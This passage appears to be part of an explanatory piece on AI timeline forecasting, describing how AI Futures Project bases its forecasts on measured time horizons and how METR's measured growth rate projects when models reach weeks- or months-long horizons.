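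The date of a named new ability is much harder to predict. AI Futures Project explains in a 2026 update that it now bases its compute threshold on measured time horizons instead of comparisons with the brain. It forecasts when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, and a colleague's moved by a similar amount.

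Measured abilities are a better starting point than brain simulations, but forecasters still have to decide what level of ability is enough. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI Futures Project guessed that AI would need a time horizon of between a few weeks and a few months to start seriously improving itself. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. At the pace METR currently measures, they would reach three working weeks in about 8 months and three working months in about 15. If horizons doubled every seven months instead, those times would be about 15 and 29 months.
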